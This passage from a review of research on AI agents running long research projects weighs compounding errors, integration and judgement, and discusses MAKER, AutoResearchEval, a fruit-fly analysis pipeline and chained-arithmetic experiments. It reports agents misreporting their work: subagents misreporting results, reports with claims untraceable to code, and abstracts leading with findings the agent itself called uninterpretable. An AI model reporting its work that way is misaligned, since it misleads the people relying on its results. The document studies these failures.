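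Steps may also get harder as a project goes on. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), accuracy on data-analysis tasks fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of the turns, but the later turns also depended on more results from earlier ones. Zhao's experiments, which ran the same steps in a shorter and a longer task, suggest that length itself can make a step harder.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds, found that even the newest models' scores fell as the number of stages grew. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as much at 13 stages as on short sequences, though its score fell least when it ran in Codex. That smaller drop is consistent with compounding errors if the Codex harness lowers the error rate per step. Compounding is harder to reconcile with the results of Horstmann and colleagues' neuroscience agents, whose decline in the full pipeline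 was not all due to earlier errors.

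## The case for software or judgement as the missing part

Some people blame missing software for agents' failures on long research projects. They argue that if the harness gives each step exactly the state it needs, no single model has to hold the project together. Aircraft manufacturing works in the same way. No employee knows how to build the whole aircraft, but drawings, part numbers and inspection records give each worker the information they need from earlier jobs. On this view, coherence is a property of the whole system, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model has a separate ability to integrate.

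*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites two studies in which the choice of harness changed agents' benchmark scores as much as the choice of model did, so the harness clearly matters. It is harder to tell whether a good enough harness could remove the problem altogether.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports success on one task, the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, models that had to produce the whole solution themselves usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

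MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues built, made a new call to a model for every move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call.

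The harness also put every move to a vote. It kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give the system about a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle, and a lead of three votes about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

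Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. Voting helps only if different calls rarely make the same mistake, so the harness also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The small steps were essential because whole sequences would rarely have matched if each call had made several moves. The computation needed for voting would then have grown exponentially with the number of moves per call.

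Splitting up the work also helps on more ordinary tasks. Anchan and Sen had a model reconcile ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, either alone or as a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and left a summary for the next. The chain was more accurate at every length. In their analysis, a fresh agent avoids the errors that come with a long context but loses whatever the summary leaves out, so splitting helps once avoiding those errors matters more than the lost information.

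### Why research resists this approach

In the Towers of Hanoi, the position of the disks and a fixed strategy are enough to choose the next move. A programmer can define the format of that state in advance. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the steps are already defined, and they gave the model the strategy. They describe this as a test of execution rather than insight, and leave open whether some important problems cannot be split up this way.

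Research projects do not come with a list of what each step will need. Nobody could have planned to tell the filter project's writer about the leaked test questions, because the agent found them only during the experiments. A harness designer might also have passed on the instruction to tune the learning rate separately but left out the reason for it.

Voting is also harder to apply because two sound plans for an experiment rarely match, so the harness would need a way to decide which answers count as the same. Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one, which was not the case on the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping.

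*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of the general principle that checking each small part separately stops errors from spreading. However, the paper's mathematical theory excludes debates between agents, whose messages are "sometimes confidently wrong". The results that research agents pass to one another can have the same defect, as in the filter project, where the invalid results table looked exactly like a valid one.

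A defender of the software view can reply that agents could work out the steps themselves. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version of MAKER in which agents propose ways to split a task and then vote on them. It showed promise on multiplying large numbers, but that task has a known method and a single right answer. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5, while several automated systems failed it. The expert had worked out what each part would need from the others, and so had done some of the integration before the agents started.

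The case for software is therefore very strong when people already know the project's structure. In open-ended research, the harness designer or a model still has to decide which facts matter to which step.

### Good engineering and rejected papers

Other researchers think that agents can carry a project from plan to paper but make poor decisions along the way. The main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in August. They took the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. The first question was whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control its personality traits. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

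For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits. The original authors then graded the papers from 1 to 6, giving the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced full papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent had built and released an iPhone app on its own. Building an app also takes many interdependent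 steps, but it is much easier to tell whether an app works than whether a research finding is worth publishing.

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes. Most of them involve judgement, but one is mainly a failure to carry instructions through the project.

| Failure mode | What happened | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the standard for publishable work | Both agents drew conclusions mainly from small, synthetic or hand-picked data | Judgement |
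| Responding uncreatively to problems | They met fundamental criticism with caveats and narrower claims | Judgement |
| Failing to backtrack | One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never started afresh, with about 110 hours left | Judgement |
| Managing resources poorly | Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check it at any time | Mostly judgement |
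| Instruction drift | Both exceeded the page limit, and one never used the paid review it had been told to get | Carrying instructions |

One episode could belong to either group. The agent working on personality traits planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. The first gave some positive results, and the agent settled on it after 5 hours. It may have lost track of the plan or decided that the other methods were not worth trying. Kirgis and colleagues discuss early commitment as a weakness in research, but they also list ignoring rules about exploration time as a form of instruction drift. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to remind the agent of its plan at hour 5 and see whether it carried on exploring.

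The nine-page limit is clearer evidence of lost instructions, because following it takes no scientific judgement. Poor judgement therefore does not explain everything that went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues think compaction contributed to the drift, though they did not test this by restoring the instructions.

A comparison of two agents also suggests that lost context was not the main problem. The harness bug forced the detector agent to restart its session 14 times and the personality agent 5 times, and each restart erased some of the agent's accumulated context. Kirgis and colleagues saw no corresponding difference in the quality of the papers. This is weak evidence, because the agents were working on different questions.

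Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a harness that had the model reread a file containing nearly all of the instructions on every turn. The agent still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did improve in one respect, by finding a real dataset instead of relying on artificial changes to the data. Because both the model and the harness changed, the repeat doesn't show how much each contributed, but it makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures.

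Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, which makes bias among the graders a little less of a concern. But the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, so it might have rejected good papers too. The task also required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing could not just report that. Kirgis's coauthors disagree about whether to call the underlying problem poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon early conclusions.

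### How often failures cross stages

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined far more runs in less depth. Their collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. Seventy pose an open question and 30 set a measurable target. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total.

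Human experts studied some of the runs and listed 45 failure patterns. An AI judge then read the logs, code, data and report from every run and recorded which patterns it found. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Eight of the 45 patterns form a cross-stage group, which accounts for 1,656 of the 12,712 failures the judge recorded (13%), according to the counts in the appendix. Most of these failures have little to do with integration. The three most common patterns in the group were reaching a target for the wrong reason, accepting outputs uncritically, and working backwards from a desired conclusion, each in about 40% of runs.

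Two patterns in the group fit integration much better. Errors spread from an early stage to later ones in 23.8% of runs, and goal drift, a gradual departure from the original aim, occurred in 7.8%. Together, these patterns make up only 2% of the recorded failures.

Fei and colleagues describe one case of each. In a weather-forecasting project, an agent fixed half of an indexing mistake, and the unfixed half inflated every error figure in the final report by about 41%. In a simulation of archive work, an agent obtained a usable first result, decided that its metric was flawed, and kept rebuilding the simulation until it ran out of time with nothing to submit. Fei and colleagues call goal drift "scarce" in their runs because agents that missed the intended question had usually missed it from the start.

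The 13% also leaves out many failures that involve integration, because the taxonomy classifies each failure by the stage where it surfaced. In 72.1% of runs, the code differed from the stated method, and in 60.5%, the report contained claims that nobody could trace to the code or logs. In 33.9%, the agent found relevant knowledge in the literature but did not use it in its design. All three are inconsistencies between stages, though an agent that reports work it never did may be cutting corners rather than forgetting. The cross-stage group is therefore a poor estimate of how common integration failures are.

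The most common pattern suggests that judgement is the missing part. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. One agent claimed that a simple model for predicting a building's energy use had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its review, it wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and the finding "uninterpretable". It still opened the abstract with that figure, although reporting a simple alternative baseline would have taken one line of code.

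### Does the fault lie in the model?

Fei and colleagues trace most of these failures to a missing "metacognitive loop". A human researcher compares a claim with the evidence, revises the claim if the evidence contradicts it, and asks whether the method was sound. They say current agents fail at one or more of these steps, and they attribute this to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness.

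The design cannot support that conclusion, because no model in Fei and colleagues' table ran in more than one harness. Six of the models ran only in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini only in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash only in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Fei and colleagues write that running one model in several harnesses helps to separate the two causes.

Among the six models run in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 had 1,396 recorded failures and Qwen3.7-Max had 1,818, so the model makes some difference. But a pattern that all six share could come from the models, from Claude Code or from the task instructions. The other two combinations changed both the model and the harness, so they don't separate these possible causes.

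The instructions may well have contributed to the most common failure. They told agents to add a peer review naming the weakest point in the argument, and to hedge if the evidence was weak, but not to repair the flaw. An agent that named a fatal problem without fixing it had done most of what it was asked to do. A good researcher would have gone further, but the 82.5% figure partly measures what agents do when nobody asks them to revise.

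Fei and colleagues also propose remedies outside the model. A harness could require the agent to compare its report with its files, or refuse a report until the agent dealt with the flaws it had named. They make an exception for agents that never recognise the limits of what they know, because software cannot flag a second hypothesis that nobody wrote down. The patterns they put in that category account for only about 7% of recorded failures. They acknowledge that they did not test whether a better harness could make up for the missing loop.

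### What a perfect record would change

Suppose the harness had a perfect record of the filter project and showed the agent the relevant part at every step. If missing software is the problem, the agent should then tune the learning rate separately, use the second set of results and report that the filter did not meet the plan's standard. Most of the gap between component scores and end-to-end success should also disappear, whichever model is used.

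If weak judgement is the problem, better software should correct the settings and files and make contradictions between stages rarer, but the research would hardly improve and expert graders would still reject the paper. The agent might stop after one small experiment, or write about faster training because that looks easier to publish, even though it could still state the original question.

Nobody has run exactly this experiment on whole research projects, although tests of written records are similar. In the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the files that contradicted a report were often in the agent's own folder, which shows that having the information on disk is not enough. A defender of the software view could fairly reply that the harness never made the agent look at those files.

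That answer works less well for the two NeurIPS questions, where the harness did supply much of the missing loop. The detector agent went through ten rounds of review and revision. The reviews included many of the criticisms that human experts later made, and the agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues found that the most damaging criticisms had appeared alongside many minor ones, and that the agent had given them all similar weight. A stricter harness could reject caveats as answers to fundamental objections, but it would first need a way to identify those objections.

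## Does the same step get harder inside a longer project?

If agents fail at long projects only because small errors accumulate, they should be as likely to get a step right within a project as on its own. If integration is a separate ability, they should fail the step more often within the project. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same step alone and as part of a longer project, and scoring it the same way both times.

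The comparison is fair only if the agent has good inputs in both cases. In the filter project, an evaluator might ask an agent to write the baseline's training configuration given only the plan and the dataset. The evaluator would then have the agent write the same file partway through the whole project, with a correct plan and dataset already on disk. If the agent had damaged the dataset earlier, the configuration might be bad only because of that damage.

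### Longer tasks without matched inputs

Most experiments on task length do not meet this standard. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks either by inserting steps that an agent cannot skip or by joining several independent tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, using models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success generally held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on websites, and later on operating systems and databases.

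With a constant error rate, the largest losses would come at the start. Instead, performance held steady and then collapsed, which suggests that something changed as the tasks grew. But the added steps may have been harder than the original ones, and one extension could add several such steps. Wang and colleagues scored whole tasks, so their results can't show whether any particular step became harder.

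*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) comes closer. It has 32 everyday projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds and set in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later parts of a project depend on earlier decisions, calculated values and files, and a project can take thousands of steps. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no combination of model and harness completed an entire project.

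Chua also tested some of the subtasks in isolation and found that agents did substantially worse on them within complete projects. The scoring criteria were identical, so stricter grading can't explain the drop. Worse inputs might, because an agent halfway through a project has to work with whatever it produced earlier. Even the best agent left more than 60% of its subtasks incomplete, so it must often have been building on faulty work.

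### A seven-stage analysis of fly behaviour

The neuroscience pipeline that Horstmann and colleagues published in June 2026 avoids this problem for three of its stages. In the experiments behind it, scientists use light to alter the activity of chosen neurons in fruit flies and measure how the insects' walking changes. An agent has to build software for seven stages:

- tracking each fly's body through a video
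- registration, which converts the tracks to a common coordinate system
- calculating features of the flies' movement from given equations
- classifying when each fly is walking
- keypoint tracking, which locates 21 points on each fly's body
- working out when each leg is on the ground
- testing statistically whether the light had an effect

The stages are substantial, averaging 447 lines of code each. Horstmann and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex, running each agent three times per condition. In one condition, the agent did a single stage. In another, it received the instructions for all seven stages and did the whole pipeline.

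Both agents passed registration, keypoint tracking and the walking classifier less often in the full pipeline, even though the scores for these stages did not depend on what the agent had produced earlier. The table also includes the statistical test, which does depend on the earlier stages.

| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, in pipeline | Codex, alone | Codex, in pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
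| Registration | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Walking classifier | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Statistical test | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the three independently scored stages, the agents passed 16 of 18 attempts when given a stage by itself and 5 of 18 when it was part of the pipeline. The difference is large, but the 18 pipeline results come from only six runs, so one bad run could account for several failures. The experiment also covers only one pipeline and two models from 2026, which newer models have since surpassed.

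Pass counts also don't show how much the work deteriorated. To pass registration, an agent had to meet the standard on at least 95% of the test videos. Average registration scores, out of 2, barely moved, from 1.93 to 1.92 for Claude Code and from 2.00 to 1.95 for Codex. The agents had become slightly less consistent. In keypoint tracking, where a score of 1 is a pass, Claude Code's score fell from 1.38 to 0.70 and Codex's from 1.36 to 0.25.

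Some of these failures had little to do with the quality of the science. Across the six pipeline runs, nearly half of the model files that agents submitted for keypoint tracking and walking classification did not follow the interface stated in the instructions, so nobody could evaluate them. Agents did not make such basic formatting errors when they did each stage alone with the same instructions. But a single-stage workspace contained only one model to submit, which left less room for confusion.

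Codex's walking classifier shows how much a broken interface can matter. It averaged 1.12 in the pipeline, almost the same as the 1.17 it scored alone, but the pipeline scores varied enormously between runs. The reported average and spread are possible only if two runs scored zero and the third about 3.4. In that third run, Codex built a much better classifier than it usually did alone, so it evidently could still build one within the pipeline.

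Other solutions really were worse. Claude Code trained its keypoint networks for fewer passes through the data. Codex left out data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), which it had used every time it did keypoint tracking alone. The walking classifiers in the pipeline also lacked features that summarise a fly's movement over a short time, which every agent had computed in the single-stage runs.

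### Restoring the correct inputs

Errors inherited from earlier stages could well explain the failure of the statistical test. To test this, Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier outputs with correct ones and ran the final stage again. The agents had to judge how the light affected each of ten genetic lines of flies, and their score is the share of lines they got right.

| Inputs to the statistical test | Claude Code | Codex |
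|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier outputs | 47% | 30% |
| Correct body tracks, other stages unchanged | 53% | 33% |
| Correct outputs from every earlier stage | 93% | 83% |
| Stage done alone | 100% | 73% |

Giving the agents correct body tracks barely helped, although they never passed the body-tracking stage even when they did it alone. Giving them correct outputs from every earlier stage helped a great deal. Most of the failure at the end of the pipeline therefore came from the agents' errors in earlier stages, as the compounding explanation predicts.

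With correct inputs, Codex did about as well on the final stage as when it did that stage alone, so Horstmann and colleagues attribute its failure entirely to the earlier stages. They think Claude Code also wrote a weaker final stage. But two of Claude Code's three runs got all ten fly lines right and the third got eight, and a difference of two lines in one run can't establish that the agents fail for different reasons.

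With the correct body tracks, Horstmann and colleagues could also score the calculation of movement features. Each agent had passed this stage in all three runs when the stage was tested on its own, but in the pipeline Claude Code never passed it and Codex passed once. This is weaker evidence that the stage itself became harder, because only the tracks had been corrected and an agent's own registration could still have introduced errors.

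The agents' final results were still poor when the project was divided into stages for them. When they received only the raw data and the scientific goal, Claude Code again got 47% of the lines right and Codex got 23%. Even these scores overstate how well the agents did, because a line can count as correct when the agent finds no effect and none exists. Over all 12 runs of the whole pipeline, with or without the stage instructions, the agents detected one of 48 real effects.

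### A chain of small sums

The fly pipeline changes many things at once. Compared with a single stage, it has longer instructions, more files, more decisions and more work to fit into the available time. Zhao ran a much simpler test in which little changes except length. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers, a and b. At each step, it multiplies its last result by the next number in list a and adds the next number in list b:

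xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ

The model has to report the result of every step. All results lie between 0 and 9, so the numbers do not grow as the chain gets longer. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, with the same starting digit and numbers.

Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new problems, partly to check an assumption that researchers make when they infer hazards from time-horizon curves. Zhao fixed the main tests before collecting the data. In the pilot, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted each problem eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48.

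That is a fall from 87% to 72% on identical steps. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, the error rate per step would have risen from about 0.6% to 1.4%. The model did better on the short version of 65 problems, worse on 17 and equally well on 18. If length made no difference, it should have done better on about as many problems as it did worse. Self-conditioning on earlier errors can't explain the gap either, because Zhao counted only runs with no mistakes up to step 24.

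The gap appeared again in every later experiment. In the second, it was 14.0 and 12.8 percentage points under two text-generation settings, and in the third it was 9.5 points. The fourth used a different open model, gpt-oss-20b. Problems of 24 steps were too easy for it, so Zhao doubled the lengths. The model's success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the problem continued to step 96.

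Being part of a longer problem reduced accuracy even more on later steps than on early ones. In the third experiment, Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate problem, starting from the correct result of step 24. Zhao's figures imply that the model completed these steps without a mistake in more than 80% of runs, but that within the 48-step problem it did so in fewer than 40% of the runs that were still correct at step 24. The model had a correct starting value in both cases, so a fixed error rate per step can't explain the difference.

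### What made the sums harder

A longer problem has longer lists and requires the model to produce more results. Zhao then separated these two changes. In some runs, the model received lists of 48 numbers with instructions to report only the first 24 results, so the second half of each list was irrelevant.

For Qwen3-8B, these longer lists lowered success on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points. Asking for 48 results instead of 24, with the lists unchanged, lowered it by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The added instruction seemed to raise it by 3.3 points, though that could also be chance. Together, the three effects give the total fall of 9.5 points.

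Asking for more steps affected gpt-oss-20b more than Qwen3-8B. Longer lists lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 16.9 points, just over half of the total drop, and asking for more results lowered it by another 11.4. Some of the model's longer runs ended without a readable answer, but the request still lowered the score by 8.2 points when Zhao excluded those runs. Input length is therefore not the only factor, even though the Qwen3-8B results alone might suggest it is.

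The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, a tiny amount for a model that can read tens of thousands, but they led it to write 1.42 times as much. The model may have had trouble finding the right number in a longer list, or it may have lost its place in its own longer reasoning. Zhao could not separate these two explanations. Most of the extra errors in the first 24 steps came near step 24. In the second experiment, the error rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the problem ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, the extra errors were not confined to the last few of the first 24 steps.

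The experiments show that a longer task can make the same step harder even when the inputs are correct. But both models are small, the task is artificial, and neither model used tools or files, so the results don't establish how large the effect is for a current agent doing research.

### Longer input, less effort or lost aims

A fixed error rate per step, compounded over the project, cannot explain these results. But a step can get harder for several reasons, some of which do not involve integration.

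Input length is the explanation with the best experimental support. In the fly pipeline, an agent had to read the instructions for all seven stages, and its own history grew as it worked. If this extra text caused the decline, irrelevant text of the same length should cause it too. In that case, the integration residual would be real but would come from a general difficulty with long inputs. Horstmann and colleagues could test this by giving an agent the instructions for all seven stages and asking it to do only keypoint tracking. This would be equivalent to Zhao's long lists with a request for 24 results.

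Zhao also tested independent sums, where the model had no running result to carry forward. Doubling their number from 24 to 48 still lowered success on the first 24 by 3.6 points, from 99.9%. Success on the chain fell by more points, but the failure rate on the independent sums rose by a larger factor because it started near zero. Zhao calls the comparison inconclusive, and it gives no good reason to think that carrying a result forward makes the effect of length worse.

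Another possibility is that agents spread their effort more thinly to finish all seven stages before the deadline, which would fit the simpler solutions in the fly pipeline. Poor time-keeping can make this worse. In one run of the whole pipeline, Claude Code stopped a training job that it thought had been running for 7.6 hours but that had started 11 minutes earlier. It had mistaken the combined working time of many processors for elapsed time.

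Zhao's results offer only mixed support for this explanation. In one version, a model has an implicit limit on its total reasoning, so it reasons less about each part of a longer task. On the independent sums, Qwen3-8B wrote slightly less per step when the task had more steps, 48 tokens instead of 54. On the chain, it wrote more per step, 195 tokens instead of 144, and still made more mistakes. For the fly agents, a direct test would require the same amount of training in both conditions. If the keypoint networks then did equally well, divided effort would explain that part of the decline.

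Earlier reasoning left in the context could also interfere with later steps. When Zhao restarted the chain at step 25, the model no longer had its reasoning about steps 1 to 24 in context, but it also had shorter lists, so either change could explain the recovery. Clearing out old reasoning is not always safe, as Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment showed. Zhao's restart worked because the model received a correct result for step 24, and in a research project somebody would have to check that result first.

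The explanation that comes closest to describing a separate ability is that the agent loses track of what the project requires, through what Horstmann and colleagues call "lapses in sustained attention across the full task". This doesn't explain Zhao's results very well, since the chain has only one simple rule and no changing plan. In HORIZON, an AI judge found agents that ignored a constraint still present in their context, such as an instruction to leave certain system files alone. But together with memory limits and false assumptions, this kind of forgetting made up only 27.5% of the failures the judge recorded. The rest were planning mistakes, misread instructions, problems with the environment and accumulated errors.

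In the fly pipeline, the unusable model files are the best candidates for a real failure of integration. The agents had the interface requirements and could meet them when they did a stage on its own, yet in the full pipeline their finished files often did not meet them. An evaluator could test this by showing the agent the requirements again when it saves a model. If the files then worked, the agent had the skill but had failed to apply the instruction at that step. The same reminder would not fix a keypoint network that had not trained for long enough.

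## Measuring integration from component and whole-project scores

Experiments on a single step can show that it gets harder inside a longer task, but they do not measure the integration residual of a whole project. To calculate it, suppose an agent completes a share E of whole projects, and passes n stages at rates c₁ to cₙ when evaluators test each one alone. The residual is

R = ln E − (ln c₁ + ln c₂ + … + ln cₙ)

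R is zero if the agent completes as many projects as the product of its component scores predicts, and negative if it completes fewer. Raising e to the power R gives the ratio of the actual completion rate to the predicted one.

The product, like the compounding formula for step errors, assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at another. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats this kind of multiplication as a property of an ideal reasoning model, so real models may not follow it.

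Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on planning, 0.80 on coding, 0.90 on experiments, 0.95 on analysis and 0.90 on writing. The product is 0.55. If the agent completes 0.30 of whole projects, R is −1.20 + 0.59, or −0.61. This corresponds to a factor of 0.54, so the agent completes about half as many projects as its component scores predict.

### What correlation can explain

Failures tend to cluster in the harder projects, which raises whole-project success above the product of the stage success rates. Whole-project success is highest, at 0.80, when every failure falls within the 20% of projects where coding fails. It is lowest, at 0.45, when no two stages fail in the same project, because the failure rates then add up to 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.55.

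If every stage is as reliable inside the project as it is alone, the success rate must therefore lie between 0.45 and 0.80. A result of 0.50 is below the prediction, but it could occur without an integration deficit if failures at different stages tended to occur in different runs. That pattern is unusual. The models in APIFlow-Bench, for example, completed chains of subtasks at a higher rate than the product of their subtask success rates.

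An agent that scores 0.30 on whole projects fails 70% of them, but stage failures at the measured rates can account for failure in at most 55% of projects. If the five stages cover all the work and the same standards apply in the stage tests and the project, at least one stage must have become less reliable inside the project.

This test gets weaker as stages are added. With ten stages at a pass rate of 0.90 each, the failure rates add up to 1, so even an agent that never completed a project could have failed only because each project happened to contain one failed stage. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing the same projects both stage by stage and as a whole, then counting how often the agent passes every stage of a project but fails the whole.

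### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2022, using GPT-3 models and questions that required two facts, and called the result the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines it as the share of questions on which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. For example, a model might correctly answer who wrote a book and when that author was born, but give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author.

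Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models and reported the gap as a share of the questions for which the model could solve every step. It fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering. Most of the models had to answer immediately, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that can write down intermediate results.

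Later work uses the name for a different quantity. Pushkin and Abbé describe Press and colleagues as comparing success on the combined task with the product of the separate success rates, which is the same comparison as the integration residual. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) also used the product, but called the shortfall a "reasoning gap". It tested pairs of school mathematics problems in which the second needed the answer to the first.

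The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a model passes each of two steps on 80 of 100 questions and answers 64 of the combined questions. The product of the two step scores is also 64%, so comparing the combined score with it shows no gap. But if the model fails both steps on the same 20 questions, it passes both steps on the other 80 and still misses at least 16 of those when it has to combine the steps. The original definition detects this failure because it applies to each question separately.

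*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that combine a commonsense choice with one piece of arithmetic. One question lists the tools in a garage and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. When asked the two steps separately, Llama 3.1 8B got them right 81.1% and 83.9% of the time, which gives a product of 68.0%. It got both steps right for 68.3% of the questions, but solved only 33.3% of the combined questions. For all 16 models with detailed results, the product was within about two percentage points of the share with both steps correct, so correlation between the steps explains almost none of the shortfall on combined questions.

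The shortfall depended on the kind of steps, as Alazraki and colleagues found little or no gap on two older tests whose questions combined two steps of the same type. People without special expertise solved 82.8% of the combined *AgentCoMa* questions and, when the steps were asked separately, got both right for 78.9%. This suggests that the combined questions were not unusually hard. But nobody answered both a question and its separate steps, so the comparison does not show how well any individual combined the steps.

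### What else enters the residual

A negative residual can come from several things besides a failure to keep a project consistent, and some influences can hide such a failure.

| Influence | Usual effect on the residual | How a study could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor inputs from earlier stages | Lowers it | Restore correct inputs and rerun the later stages |
| Repair of earlier errors | Raises it | Save every version and score the first and last separately |
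| Work missing from the list of components | Lowers it | Test every necessary step, including the final assembly |
| Different standards, budgets or numbers of attempts | Either | Keep all of them the same in both tests |
| Sampling error | Either | Repeat whole projects and report a confidence interval |

Horstmann and colleagues restored correct inputs in their fly pipeline. Jiang and colleagues also had judges apply the same scoring guides to stagewise and end-to-end work.

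Missing components are easy to overlook. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had another model divide 354 mathematics problems into intermediate results. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the six models they tested could produce every tested result separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given all those results. Removing problems with suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

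Those models may still have failed at an ordinary step. The separate tests left out the last step, which turns the intermediate results into the final answer, because testing it would have given the answer away. The problems were also unrepresentative, because Wang and colleagues chose ones that a smaller model had failed to solve even though it could produce the intermediate results.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that allowing several attempts can create a gap even for a model with no deficit. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of two independent parts and gets two attempts. It has a 75% chance of solving a given part at least once, so the product for the two parts is 56%. To solve the whole, it must get both parts right in the same attempt, and the chance of that happening at least once is 44%. Scoring single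 attempts removes this effect.

Liu and colleagues also found that component scores can depend heavily on the prompt. Four DeepSeek models averaged 36.2% on the second of two unrelated mathematics problems when the prompt left out the first problem, and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer. The two prompts also gave different instructions. A residual calculated from either score could be misleading if the full project presented the problem differently.

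Sampling error is a serious obstacle when projects are expensive to run. If the evaluator in the worked example had tested each stage 20 times and run 20 whole projects, an approximate 95% interval for the factor of 0.54 would be 0.25 to 1.15, which includes 1, meaning no deficit. With 100 of each, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.76. Nearly four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the whole projects, so extra stage tests would reduce it only slightly.

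The formula also fails when a success rate is zero, as it is for whole projects in HandsOffBench and for body tracking in the fly pipeline, because zero has no logarithm. It doesn't work for scores that give partial credit either. If two stages each earn 80 out of 100 points, the expected project score is not necessarily 64.

### Continuing someone else's project

Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether agents respect a project's research state. They built ARE-bench, published in November 2026, from researchers' recorded sessions with AI agents. Each of its 75 tasks is a real request from a session, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper. The agent receives the project folder as it stood when the researcher made the request, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. It also receives a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten on average.

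The agent then does only that one step, so ARE-bench measures how well an agent uses a research state that others left, not whether it could have maintained that state through a whole project.

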